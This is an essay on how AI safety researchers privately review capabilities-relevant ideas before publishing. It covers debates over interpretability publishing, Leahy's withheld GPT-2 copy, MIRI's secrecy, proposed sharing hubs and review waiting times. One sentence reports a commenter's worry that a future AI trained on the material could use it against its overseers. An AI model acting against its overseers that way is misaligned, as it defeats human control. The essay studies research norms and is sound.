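When a reviewer tells an author not to post something, usually neither writes about it, so most of the advice on record is general opinion about whole kinds of research. A handful of accounts describe what people said about a particular idea, paper or model, and few of those give the reviewer's reasons.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* contains the largest set of general opinions. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan asked people in the alignment field for their views and printed five replies separately, because the views were so different that they seemed hard to combine. They didn't say how they chose the five or whether anyone declined. The replies show which positions experienced people held, but not how common each was.

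The post gives only first names for three of the five respondents, Richard, Lucius and Neel. Neel is Neel Nanda, who refers to the grokking work in his reply. Lucius is probably Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Hobbhahn helped found in 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists Bushnaq as a co-author alongside two of the other respondents, Nanda and Stephen Casper. The post doesn't say who Richard is.

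### Opinions on publishing interpretability research

Richard supported publishing almost all interpretability work and put the danger far down the list of worries. Richard assumed by default that people who objected were following a moral rule more than estimating effects, and distrusted new rules of this kind for such complex decisions. Richard thought anyone who did want rules should start with bigger matters, such as how effective altruists deal with AI labs.

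Nanda also favoured publishing, but worried more about direct effects, such as a result that gives capabilities researchers a useful idea. Nanda thought it was too hard, and too paralysing, to try to trace indirect effects, such as bringing new people into the field or producing a fundamental insight that somebody else later builds on. Nanda wanted interpretability to become a large field with many academics, some of them excited about capabilities, and so considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard.

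This led Nanda to accept some work that plainly helps both capabilities and alignment. Using interpretability to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably do both, and Nanda thought researchers needed the practice. A better understanding of superposition also seemed well worth its capabilities externalities.

Casper pointed out that many methods for making a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, and thought these might be especially important to publish. But Casper also thought that if work was too risky to publish, it would often be better not to do it at all, and that anyone who did take on risky work should have no stake in any profits from it.

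Nanda agreed that most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. This advice comes too late for an author who has found something by accident, but they can still take it as a reason not to develop the idea further.

Lucius thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still very bad. To align a language model and detect deception, researchers would probably have to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without automated training. Lucius expected that much understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, because people had found current network designs largely by guesswork and could probably find much better ones.

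Lucius therefore wanted the field to prepare for success. Organisations and independent researchers had little infrastructure for talking to one another in confidence. If formal vetting and non-disclosure agreements were too much, they could at least make it normal to ask for an informal promise of secrecy. Setting this up later would take time when the field had the least to spare.

A commenter with a very similar view doubted that anyone could sort insights into those that help alignment and those that help capabilities. Quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a part for bombs and a part for reactors, and the commenter expected the same of a theory of neural networks. People would often learn only years after publication whether an insight had helped alignment or capabilities more. If so, a senior reviewer can still recognise an old idea or a faulty experiment, but may be no better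 than the author at predicting what a new idea will lead to.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community that shared its research freely among its members but with no one else. Members would promise not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. An author in 2023 had no such community to send an idea to.

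### Payor's objection

The alignment researcher James Payor went further than most of the five in the comments. Payor argued that whole classes of interpretability work aim to understand network designs, and that success would make those designs easier to improve. Payor therefore thought it was a mistake to seek prestige for the field quickly, because much of it would come from people who work on capabilities, and they would give the most credit to whatever helped them most.

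Payor also described a pattern in which researchers come to understand their networks a little better, someone uses this understanding to build a larger or more complicated network, and the new network is again poorly understood. Payor admitted that the examples weren't great and that not much had happened yet in either direction.

Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been harmful. Nanda was surprised that Payor saw so little upside, and suspected that interpretability researchers published too little for wider audiences, except perhaps in blog posts. Another commenter thought people underestimated the benefits because they expected a single clean insight to solve interpretability. This commenter thought better understanding would push the whole industry towards models that people can understand. Payor replied that someone could build a powerful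 AI out of well-understood parts and still not understand the AI.

Someone asked Payor how researchers could keep work within a trusted circle outside a single organisation, and whether there were any case studies. Payor offered none. Payor had mostly meant keeping work inside one research group and had no better answer for independent researchers. One possibility Payor raised was a version of LessWrong where authors choose who can read each paper, perhaps with a legal promise not to use it for capabilities without permission. Payor also suggested recruiting through workshops with invited participants instead of publicity.

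A commenter who taught at the University of Melbourne had colleagues who were already publishing many machine learning papers and would continue regardless. If the commenter persuaded some of them to work on interpretability, they would probably choose projects that also helped capabilities, but even that seemed better than their current work. An interpretability paper from these researchers would replace a more harmful one, which isn't true for an independent author who would otherwise publish nothing.

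Payor's view soon gained some support. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post from September 2023, argues that people apply an uneven standard when they dismiss the danger because interpretability has led to almost no lasting improvements in capabilities. According to the post, it had led to just as few in alignment. The only new alignment method the post names as coming from interpretability is steering a model by adding to its internal activity. It judges that papers using interpretability for capabilities far exceeded those using it for alignment in number and quality.

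Paper counts are a poor measure of a finding's worth because capabilities has many more researchers. If a result were equally useful to both fields and one had ten times as many people, that field would produce about ten times as many papers from it. But total use matters more than use per researcher when deciding whether to publish, so the comparison still counts against Richard's view. How much it counts depends on whether those papers made a lasting difference, and the H3 case suggests that at least some didn't.

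### Why general opinions are weaker evidence

The invented letter to Dr Marsh, about a training trick found while studying how small models store facts, shows why it is difficult for an author to predict a reviewer's answer from opinions like these.

Richard would presumably publish the work on how models store facts, but his "almost all" allows exceptions, and a training trick is an obvious candidate. The trick seems to fail Nanda's test, because it would help capabilities researchers without explaining much about models. Casper would probably advise against developing it. Lucius might share it under a promise of secrecy, and Soares would keep it inside his closed community. So all five could advise leaving the trick out of a public post, although their general positions differ widely.

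They would probably disagree about an ordinary finding, such as another circuit in a small model. Richard, Nanda and Casper would have little reason to hold it back, while Soares's ideal community would keep even this from outsiders. The 2023 disagreement was largely about ordinary research, but authors mostly ask for private review because an idea seems unusual.

One commenter called publishing interpretability work a relatively straightforward "yes", but was less sure about a particular case. Someone asked whether to give the whole world an imaginary tool that explains every mechanism in a network in plain language, or keep it private for a while. The commenter replied that this case was unclear, and that it wasn't a central one, since the main benefit of publishing is faster interpretability research and such a tool would have more or less finished that research.

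People also state general opinions in public. One commenter thought LessWrong rewarded authors for caution about capabilities more than was reasonable, while researchers whose field grows by publishing face the opposite pressure. A reviewer answering one author in private has less reason to try to please either group.

Three of the five, assuming Lucius is Bushnaq, later co-authored the public list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Its authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits, and universities including Harvard and MIT. A list of open problems isn't the kind of result Lucius worried about, so co-authoring it didn't contradict the earlier opinion. But the list suggests that Soares's closed community had become even less practical by 2025, since people at AI companies and universities were openly setting the field's agenda together.

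### Two questions to LessWrong readers

Few authors have described asking about a specific idea. One who did was the LessWrong user with the idea for more humanlike AI systems. The user doubted that an outsider could have found a real capabilities insight, and expected someone in the field to reply that they had tried it without interesting results.

One respondent thought testing the idea was obviously the best of the user's seven options, but a lot to ask for something so speculative, and that the user would not be at fault for doing nothing. The respondent recommended testing only if the user had the time and energy. Otherwise, they recommended waiting for replies to the public question and dropping the idea if no suitable scientist got in touch.

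The user later reported telling a friend closer to AI research and then doing nothing more. The user didn't say what the friend advised, so the friend may have recognised the idea, thought it wouldn't work, thought it dangerous, or had no opinion. The account therefore doesn't establish that the review stopped a hazardous post or showed the worry to be groundless.

Another respondent praised the decision to do nothing, and regretted that people who make it never learn whether it mattered. The respondent imagined that perhaps 30 people in the 1980s had noticed the same trick for making nuclear or biological weapons and all had kept quiet. This is a guess, and it is improbable unless each person was very likely to keep quiet. If each did so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all 30 did would be only about 4%. For an even chance, each person's probability would need to be 0.977.

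In the other thread, a user had found a paper whose method seemed alarmingly powerful and ran on individual computers. The paper was already circulating in a discussion group whose members, the user believed, would readily use it to gain power. The user asked readers what to do, and was inclined to share the paper in a draft with a few people who ought to know about it.

Their answers conflicted:

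- One recommended the Effective Altruism community health team, through a form addressed to an "AGI risk landscape watch team". The respondent knew the people involved and vouched for them, and said that someone was setting up an organisation for exactly this purpose.
- Another told the user to go to a trusted confidant before doing anything, and to lean strongly towards inaction wherever the unilateralist's curse might apply.
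- A third recommended posting about the paper on LessWrong, as well as mentioning it in comments on relevant articles. This would reach many people who cared about safety and do little to popularise the method among capabilities researchers.
- A fourth suggested emailing Anthropic. If the company didn't show that it understood, the user should try the next friendliest alignment researchers, and stop when telling one more person would do more harm than good.
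- The fifth thought there was no good way to deal with such situations and wondered about an encrypted system for sharing ideas in part.

The user hadn't named the paper, so none of these people could judge the method. They could only advise on whom to tell, and their answers depended on whom they trusted. The third respondent trusted LessWrong's readers to make good use of the paper, and the fourth trusted an AI company.

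In a separate comment, someone asked whether a paper like this would go unnoticed if the user stayed silent. The user replied that attention is a matter of degree, since readers might have seen a paper without realising how powerful it was. For that reason, the user said, the most competent capabilities researchers avoid advertising their reading lists and try to build the next step first. Another commenter suggested telling one or two people who worked directly on safety, which was close to the user's original plan.

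The user later added a note calling the paper "small potatoes", and the word "again" in the note suggests that earlier alarms had ended the same way. But the user still thought the approach was very promising, so the note shows that the alarm about this paper was excessive, not that the method was harmless. The user didn't say in the note whether they took any of the advice or how they reached the new judgement.

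### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

The best-documented case concerns a model and took place mostly in public. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious uses such as spam and false news. Connor Leahy, who later led Conjecture and coordinated its secrecy policy, was then a student. He built a copy in about 200 hours, using free computing time from Google and €600–800 of his own money. On 6 June, in an essay of about 11,000 words including supporting arguments, Leahy (2019) announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody convinced him that this was wrong.

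Leahy read every comment, email and message he received, and thought that perhaps most of the people who wrote supported him. Three OpenAI employees, Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked to him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated the decision far more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about possible dangers and how governments and intelligence agencies work. He still wasn't really convinced. Then a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, changed his view. Leahy published his decision not to release the model on 13 June, a week after his announcement.

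Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2. He was persuaded by the argument that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed accepted safety customs before then. They should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule, even if their worry later proved mistaken. Releasing the copy would have weakened that custom just as it was forming.

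The discussions also corrected an error. Leahy's *Addendum* explains that, with help from OpenAI, he found that his model was much weaker than the original GPT-2. Its perplexity was 2.3, 5.5 and 12.7 times GPT-2's on three standard tests. He had let training data mix with the test data, used metrics whose math he didn't understand, and taken his sample texts from a model only about halfway through training. He thought the finished copy was less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released.

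Leahy said this discovery at first made him more willing to release the model, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. He called the decision to withhold it mostly symbolic, a way to show good faith before somebody succeeded where he had failed. In the *Addendum* he also gave one practical reason for withholding it, that others might save computing time by starting from his copy. The review changed what he did, but it probably prevented very little direct harm.

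LessWrong users disagreed about why Leahy had changed his mind. One thought the respectful attention of prominent people was essential, and imagined that he would have released the model out of spite if anonymous message board users had made the same arguments with insults. Another objected that an hour with the most prominent people involved hadn't been enough to change his mind, and that he had answered many rude comments seriously. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, a reviewer who wants an author to listen should avoid treating the author as reckless.

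They also disagreed about whether he should have gone to OpenAI privately first. One commenter would have emailed the company, waited two or three days, then warned that the plan would become public if no reply came within another two or three days. But Shlegeris later confirmed that he wouldn't have talked to Leahy without the public announcement, so a private approach might have missed the most important conversation. The commenter replied that nobody could have predicted this, and that Leahy could have published his reasoning after a private discussion.

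Some of this applies to reviewing an idea privately. Leahy set a date, said what he planned to do, and asked for objections while he could still change the plan. People who knew the original model well found a mistake he had missed. Someone outside the company changed his mind when its own employees couldn't, perhaps partly because the outsider had no release decision to defend.

But Leahy could describe his project to thousands of strangers without giving them the model. A full description of a capabilities insight is often enough for someone else to use it, so its author can't hold the same public debate. The argument about custom is also harder to apply, because Leahy was about to override a visible decision by OpenAI, whereas usually nobody has decided anything about a forum author's idea. And a reviewer who would respond only to a public announcement would probably not respond to a small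 private post.

### Soares's team at MIRI

A small research team at MIRI had something closer to a standing reviewer. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, recalls working there from September 2022 to September 2023. Soares loosely mentored the team, spending about four hours a day with it every sixth week.

A member of the team commented that Soares believed most strongly that their way of thinking could be dangerous if it spread. The member first wrote that Soares would work with people only if they kept his ideas private, but then corrected this to say he had demanded it in only a couple of cases. The member added that the team preferred to get his opinion because he saw the risks differently.

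The member estimated the danger by multiplying the chance that the way of thinking was useful by the chance that it would spread to the wider field:

| Chance that it is useful | Danger if the team is careful (15% chance of spreading) | Danger if the team talks to many people but doesn't publish (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, the member's later estimate | about 2% | 7.5% |
| 45%, the member's earlier estimate | about 7% | 22.5% |

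The member said that all the numbers were very rough and that it was hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. Still, by these estimates, wide private discussion would be more than three times as dangerous as careful sharing, even if nobody published anything.

The team worried that an inexperienced group might have little chance of a big success, while sharing its ideas carried a fixed 15% chance of greatly helping capabilities. If a success did as much good as that help did harm, the project would need more than a 15% chance of success to be worthwhile. With the member's later estimates of the danger, it would need only about a 2% to 7.5% chance.

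The member and Soares struggled to settle the matter by argument. Soares trusted his own judgement more than any argument they could make in terms the member understood, and the member thought this distorted the discussion. As the year went on, the member wanted less secrecy. By then the team had specific research directions and could ask for feedback on those without sharing the way of thinking behind them.

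It was also unclear who had the final say. A reply apparently from Soares describes an understanding that the others owed their privacy obligations to Vivek Hebbar, a team member, and to his best judgement. The writer had tried to tell the whole team this several times but accepted that the message might not have got through. An author working with others should therefore find out whether a reviewer is giving advice or setting a condition, and make sure the others know too.

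### A decision to promote a post

In another case, someone judged a specific post and published their reasons. The post argued that AI might be in an "overhang", where developers could quickly build much more capable systems with resources they already have. It was already public, but LessWrong was considering whether to curate it, which would make it more prominent and email it to more readers. A reader asked the person considering curation why they no longer saw an infohazard.

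They gave several reasons. The view was already fairly common in machine learning, so withholding one post about it would make little difference, while a good summary might help people coordinate. The post also discussed safety more than the next one like it probably would. Curation would mostly reach readers who cared about safety, and the post had already drawn a lot of attention on Hacker News, a technology forum, so most of any harm had probably already happened.

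These reasons are specific and checkable, and an author could reasonably ask a private reviewer for the same level of detail. But some apply only after publication. Before posting, an author can't rely on the idea already being public, and can't be sure that most readers will care about safety.

### The cases together

The table includes the newcomer whose request to a more experienced person led to *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*.

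| Question | Who advised | Advice | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to post an idea for more humanlike AI interaction | LessWrong readers, then a friend closer to AI research | Readers suggested testing it, asking around or dropping it; the friend's answer is unknown | The user dropped it | The user's account |
| What to do about an alarming capabilities paper | LessWrong readers | Conflicting: confide in someone, post, email Anthropic, or contact the community health team | The user later thought the paper minor | Public thread |
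| Whether to release a copy of GPT-2 (6–13 June 2019) | OpenAI employees, Shlegeris and many members of the public | Shlegeris argued for safety customs; many others supported release | Leahy withheld the model | Leahy's published account and other people's comments |
| What a MIRI team could share (September 2022 to September 2023) | Soares | Keep some ideas private | The team was cautious; one member came to want less secrecy | Accounts by people involved |
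| Whether to curate a post about an AI overhang | The person considering curation | Little added danger and some benefit | They supported curation | Their own published comment |
| Whether a newcomer should publish an alignment idea | Someone more experienced | Unknown | The newcomer later thought their caution had been excessive | The newcomer's account |

There seems to be no public account from 2024 to 2026 in which an author describes a capabilities insight, says who reviewed it, and reports that the reviewer cleared it or asked for cuts. Authors often thank people for comments on a draft, but this doesn't show that anyone considered whether the draft was hazardous.

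None of the six cases clearly shows a reviewer finding a dangerous idea and stopping its publication. In two of them, the model or paper that caused alarm turned out to be weaker than it had seemed. That fits Millidge's experience of being shown supposedly hazardous ideas that were years old. Specialists helped Leahy measure his model, but nobody knows how the other user reached the verdict on the paper.

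The cases with detailed reasons were also the most public. Shlegeris and OpenAI's staff knew exactly what Leahy had built, and anyone could read the overhang post. Where people kept the content private, the surviving advice is mostly about whom to trust. These accounts could therefore make it seem that reviewers discuss procedure and rarely examine ideas, because any close examination of a secret idea would have been the least likely to leave a record.

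### Why suppressed ideas are missing

The public record will make reviewers seem more permissive than they are, because an author who takes advice not to post has little reason to mention the review, and doing so may draw attention to the idea, while an author whose idea passes can safely thank the reviewer in the post. If reviewers stopped 20 ideas out of 100, and authors later mentioned one in 20 of the stopped ideas and one in four of the others, the public would see one stopped idea and 20 cleared ones. Reviewers would then seem to stop about 5% of ideas instead of 20%.

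Secrecy can also produce exaggerated claims. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Millidge argued that people gain status by hinting at a dangerous idea, since it makes them seem clever and responsible. Others can't challenge the idea without seeing it, and the people hinting at it rarely test it. Stories about withheld breakthroughs are therefore poor evidence that reviewers have prevented harm. The record probably includes too few confirmed suppressions and may include too many unconfirmed ones.

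AI companies may hold many more of the missing cases. Tan (2026), an outsider, guessed in May that labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings reveal too much about capabilities secrets such as how the labs refine models after initial training. If so, the people with the most experience of these decisions are the least free to describe them, and they may withhold findings for commercial advantage as well as safety.

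In *niplav's shortform*, niplav and a co-author outlined a system that would reward people for not publishing infohazards and make withheld ideas easier to count. A researcher would write a description of the idea, the longer the better, and compute a cryptographic record from it. The record could later prove that the text existed on a certain date without revealing what it said. They thought the drawbacks probably outweighed the benefits in biosecurity but not in AI capabilities research, where people's habits of sharing were already poor.

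The number of records would show how many ideas people claimed to have withheld, but not how many were dangerous. To find that out, someone would have to wait until the ideas had become public in some other way, then read the descriptions and check how many had worked. Paying people for each record would also give them a reason to submit worthless ideas, so the system would need to delay payment until after that check.

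## How often private review happened and how long it took

Nobody appears to have published how many capabilities insights authors have sent for private review or how long reviewers took to answer. Indirect evidence suggests that alignment researchers often show one another unpublished work, but mostly to improve it rather than to check whether it is safe to post.

### Private drafts and thanks

A LessWrong user who was often invited to comment on AI safety drafts in Google Docs noticed that these drafts could get ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never joined public discussions. The user thought this was wasteful because many of the arguments were never made public, and asked other readers why it happened.

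Most of the answers were unrelated to danger. Authors wanted to choose the critics most likely to help, and to make their mistakes where nobody could screenshot them. One commenter said that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long. A member of the LessWrong team mentioned infohazards, organisations' reputations and semi-secret information, but thought that for many documents literal secrecy mattered less than a general feeling of trust.

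Some of these drafts were never published. The user who asked the question got access to a couple of important unpublished ones only after hearing about them by accident and requesting an invitation. Another person admitted to keeping drafts unpublished because it is safer to be wrong in a draft. So a draft staying private is little evidence that a reviewer thought it hazardous.

Counting the posts that thank people for reading a draft would not show how often drafts were reviewed for capabilities insights, because readers mostly answer the question they were asked. Someone checking whether an argument is clear may never wonder whether a capabilities researcher could use it, or may assume that the author has already thought about that. Even when Conjecture thanked many people for feedback on its infohazard policy, it didn't say whether any of them had considered if the policy itself was safe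 to publish.

A lot of feedback also goes unacknowledged. In *PSA* (2025), Justis, a professional editor who comments on LessWrong drafts for free, mentions that most users of the service don't credit the help. Counting acknowledgements would therefore overstate the number of safety reviews and understate the amount of feedback. Authors could fix the first problem by saying what they asked reviewers to check, for example by thanking two people "for checking this for capabilities externalities".

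The editing services give some idea of how many authors want a reader before they publish. In *Editing available for EA Forum drafts*, Aaron Gertler offered to read anyone's draft as part of a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had worked with 70 people by November 2020. A copyeditor for one of the forum services once reported handling 32 posts in a month, slightly more than usual. Neither said how many drafts came from authors worried about hazards. Gertler's examples of what an author might ask were whether a post was too obvious, whether it belonged on the forum, and whether particular paragraphs worked.

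### What authors have said about their own habits

Leake, the forum user who didn't feel able to message Yudkowsky about every new post, has described something closer to regular private review. In *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, Leake wrote of increasingly wanting to publish posts that might help capabilities. Leake sometimes made that judgement alone and sometimes with advice from trusted peers. Leake's habit was to send these posts as unlisted pages to a very small group, but Leake didn't say how many posts or readers there were or how quickly anyone replied.

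Leake wanted a LessWrong feature that would let authors choose which people or groups could open a post, perhaps with a small warning sign next to the title. An author might trust everyone at MIRI or on some standard list. A single list of trusted users wouldn't be enough, because someone who writes a post suitable for senior researchers shouldn't automatically be able to read everything those researchers can.

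Other ideas never reach a reviewer because the author abandons them first. The LessWrong user porby told a newcomer that one strategy for questionable, little-known ideas was not to work on them, and had dropped a few research directions for that reason. A count of reviews would miss these decisions, as well as many made inside organisations. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep its research private by default, so a researcher there wouldn't have needed to ask a colleague before keeping an idea quiet. Anthropic has said that it considers releases case by case and has a formal infohazard review for difficult ones, but there seems to be no public figure for how many go through it.

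There is no count for biosecurity either, but one remark suggests that requests were few. In the discussion that the user more better started, the respondent who worried that talking to experienced people doesn't scale well added that this probably wasn't a problem yet at that stage of the field.

### Porby's shared system

In September 2022 porby proposed a private system for alignment work that authors can't safely publish. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes three imaginary researchers who might use it:

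- The first works independently on how models behave when they meet unfamiliar inputs, and stumbles on a trick that makes networks generalise much faster. With it, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a workstation predicts text better than text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. The trick might help someone else's safety work, but telling the wrong person could bring powerful AI much closer. The researcher has no trusted contacts and wonders whether to send Yudkowsky an email "composed mostly of AAAAAA".
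- The second wants to start a project that touches on capabilities results from an obscure subfield. The results are already public, but most capabilities researchers probably don't know them. Asking on a forum whether anyone in alignment has already tried the project could draw attention to them.
- The third works at a large technology company, where a team has incidentally found something important for alignment. The company won't pursue or publish it because it doesn't advance capabilities, but also considers it risky to release because it might reveal future products. The researcher eventually gives up.

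A good reviewer could help the first two. The third mainly lacks the employer's permission, which no outside reviewer can give.

The system would have been a central place for anything that wasn't obviously safe to make public. Anyone could submit material, from a single question to a whole paper with its data and code, and set minimum requirements for reading it. Users would need explicit approval to read submissions, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive ones. Those with access would have to monitor submissions and advise people without access, for instance by telling the second researcher that someone had already tried the project.

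Contracts would back up the technical security, since companies would want a legal guarantee before sharing anything. Porby saw two difficulties. Permissions couldn't follow a single ranking of access levels, because a company might accept a reader from a nonprofit but refuse one from a competitor. Companies might also regard anyone who had signed as legally "tainted", which could discourage lab employees from joining.

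Porby proposed only ordinary good security for the hub, which wasn't intended to hold all the most dangerous secrets. Porby thought a rival could far more easily hire a senior person from a capabilities company than kidnap a reader. One commenter wanted an encrypted library, or even a paper one, so that a future AI couldn't train on the material and use it against its overseers. Porby agreed that keeping the material out of training data was easy and worthwhile, but didn't want to sacrifice much convenience for it.

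A place to submit such work might also encourage more of it. Porby expected this to be fairly harmless, because it would most encourage people who had held back out of worry about publishing. That is plausible for the first users, but once the system was well known, it could also attract people who had never been worried and just wanted an audience of senior researchers.

Porby then asked people in the field, who generally said the system might be useful if it were widely adopted but didn't solve a problem any of them had. None of about a dozen people was enthusiastic about coordinating it. Without volunteers, someone would have to pay highly trusted, well-informed people to manage other researchers' submissions instead of doing research, which porby thought was questionable. Porby also came to expect that employees of large organisations wouldn't submit anything they wouldn't publish openly.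 Porby concluded that there was a real gap but that this proposal didn't fill it well.

A dozen refusals don't show that nobody would have done the job. If porby had asked a random sample of suitable people, as many as 22% of such people could have been willing and there would still have been about a 5% chance of twelve refusals (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the sample wasn't random, and the hub needed several willing people who had the right knowledge and everyone's trust.

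The poll is better evidence of the supply of reviewers than of demand from authors. Porby guessed that only a modest share of the field's work would need to go through the hub, and hoped that this and the field's tiny size would keep the coordinators' work manageable.

### Leventov's simpler version

Roman Leventov, another LessWrong user, was much more optimistic. In a comment on porby's proposal, Leventov suggested a single private space, like a lab's shared documents and chat, with no separate permission for each item. People could post research there and debate the merits of different ways to build advanced AI. An AI safety lab or a group of labs would run it. Outsiders could join without becoming employees if they signed agreements on secrecy, competition and publication.

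This would remove most of the coordinators' work, because members could find related projects themselves. Porby accepted that it was more practical in this respect. But every member could read everything, so one careless person could leak it all. An author with an especially hazardous idea would still need to choose readers one by one. Leventov also recognised that few people might be willing to join a space run by a single lab, because academics want to publish, but hoped that a group of labs would avoid this problem.

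Leventov couldn't imagine such a space going unused. Three people, including Leventov and porby, had been frustrated enough to write LessWrong posts about the problem. Readers had agreed with them, and another safety researcher had privately said the same. Leventov therefore suspected that "a large fraction" of safety researchers regularly came across capabilities ideas and spent a lot of mental effort managing them while still trying to publish something.

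That guess seems to be the strongest claim anyone has made about frequency, and it is based on four people and some favourable comments. People who write about a problem are more likely than others to have it. Porby's dozen people are weak evidence against the guess, since none had a problem that the hub would have solved, but they may already have had trusted colleagues to ask. The guess is also about how often researchers come across capabilities ideas, which could happen every week without their ever asking for a review.

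Leventov replied to the poll that the failure to share work is a problem for the whole field, so a system could be worth building even if no individual researcher needed it. That is a fair point, but someone would still have to pay for the system and run it.

### The watch team

One reply to the user with the alarming capabilities paper mentioned another attempt, a contact form for an "AGI risk landscape watch team", meant for use until a dedicated organisation was ready. There seems to be no public account of what happened to the form or the organisation.

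Nobody in the thread reported using the form, and no figures have appeared on how many messages the team received or how quickly it answered them. The team may have worked quietly for years or never properly started. An author who finds an old link to the form shouldn't assume that anyone still reads submissions. It would be safer to send a short enquiry that leaves out the idea, and to try someone else if nobody replies.

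### Promised and measured waiting times

Most published wait times are promised or expected times for ordinary feedback. The LessWrong editor aims to respond within about a day, and Justis makes the same offer on the EA Forum.

| Who reads the draft | Time given | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Justis on LessWrong | About a day | Users with at least 100 karma, the site's reputation points |
| Justis on the EA Forum | About a day | Users with at least 200 karma |
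| EA Forum staff | Possibly longer than the editor | Anyone |
| Gertler, until December 2021 | A deadline set by the author, such as two weeks | Anyone |

Nobody has published data on how often these services met their targets. Gertler asked the 70 people for their opinions of the help, and the 39 who replied gave it an average score of 8.3 out of 10. One complained of waiting too long for the first answer, and Gertler agreed. Gertler also warned that authors with awkward deadlines might be told that help would probably not be possible.

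These times probably understate the wait for a private review. An editor is paid to read drafts and can judge most of them without specialist knowledge, but judging a capabilities insight nearly always requires an outside expert. When LessWrong introduced its service, the site's staff expected to answer within a day or two, but said that finding an outside expert could take longer, without giving a figure.

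There are fewer records of how long review took. Leahy changed his mind about GPT-2 in a week, but that review was mostly public. At MIRI, Soares met with the research team every sixth week, so a question that came up just after one of those weeks could have waited about five weeks unless someone wrote to him sooner. This estimate is inferred from the schedule, because no one recorded how long particular questions waited.

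### A survey of 47 people

The best figures on whether senior people answer at all come from a survey about funding. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) that such work might speed up AI by revealing commercial uses or helping researchers improve their designs faster. Cotra thought the benefits outweighed this risk, but wanted to check that going ahead wouldn't be a case of the unilateralist's curse.

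Cotra sent the survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. They received a one-page summary of the arguments, a roughly four-page description and a short form with a deadline. Thirty people (64%) answered. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 also said their first instinct was to feel torn. Open Philanthropy went ahead with the plan.

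The respondents who allowed Cotra to name them included Bostrom, Christiano, Hubinger, Shlegeris and Soares, so even very prominent people will sometimes answer a short question about capabilities risk. But a large funder was asking about its own plans, and the question contained no secret. A stranger asking for a promise of confidentiality would probably get fewer replies.

The survey doesn't give an exact waiting time. People probably had no more than about five weeks to respond, since Cotra had written the longer description in late July and early August and the deadline was 8 September. Cotra published the results on 14 November, 67 days after the deadline. Part of that time presumably went into revising the plan, which became two calls for proposals.

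### The delays at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes six months as the upper limit and reports that the company blocked some papers entirely.

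The motive was largely commercial. Former employees told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

DeepMind's six-month embargo is a poor guide to how long a colleague would take, because it is a deliberate delay that would last six months even if the reviewers decided in an afternoon. A colleague who agrees to read one page may need only twenty minutes and spend the rest of the wait on other work. DeepMind also pays its researchers while they wait and can forbid them to publish, whereas an independent author usually has no salary from the project but can post as soon as a deadline passes.

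### Who bears the cost of silence

A reviewer loses almost nothing by ignoring a stranger's message, but the author may lose weeks of work or credit for the idea. Well-connected authors lose the least because they can ask another colleague the next day.

Suppose an author asks one person at a time and moves on after two weeks without a reply. If each person answers in time with probability *p*, the author waits an average of 2 × (1/*p* − 1) weeks on unanswered messages before reaching someone who replies. The first row below uses the response rate from Cotra's survey, and the other two use guesses for less well-known authors.

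| Chance that each person answers within two weeks | Weeks lost, asking one at a time | Chance that at least one of five people answers, asking all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |

The middle column assumes the author never runs out of people to ask. A newcomer who knows only three suitable reviewers, each with a 0.2 chance of answering, has about a 51% chance of hearing from none of them (0.8³).

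Asking one person at a time limits how many people learn the idea, but it is slow. An author can avoid most of the delay by sending five people a first message that leaves out the mechanism, then explaining the idea to whoever replies first and bringing in others only if necessary. No more people learn how the idea works than if the author had asked them one at a time.

Newcomers also have trouble getting into the networks where private review happens. A defender of private drafts thought their greatest drawback was that people who would benefit from good early criticism might never get access, but said outsiders could still earn invitations by commenting well in public. That works for most research, but it doesn't help someone whose only impressive result is the one they are afraid to post.

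One newcomer in the discussion of porby's proposal needed a trusted reader within days of starting research. They wanted feedback to avoid wasting time on useless directions, and were willing to write regular updates in a chat channel that a mentor could read whenever convenient. But the channel would also contain potentially harmful ideas, and they didn't know whom they could safely add. Porby advised getting to know people through training programmes or a grant. Porby also thought that many researchers would answer a polite private message, and that it was better to let them decide whether they had time than to assume they didn't. Porby considered setting up a register of people willing to answer occasional questions.

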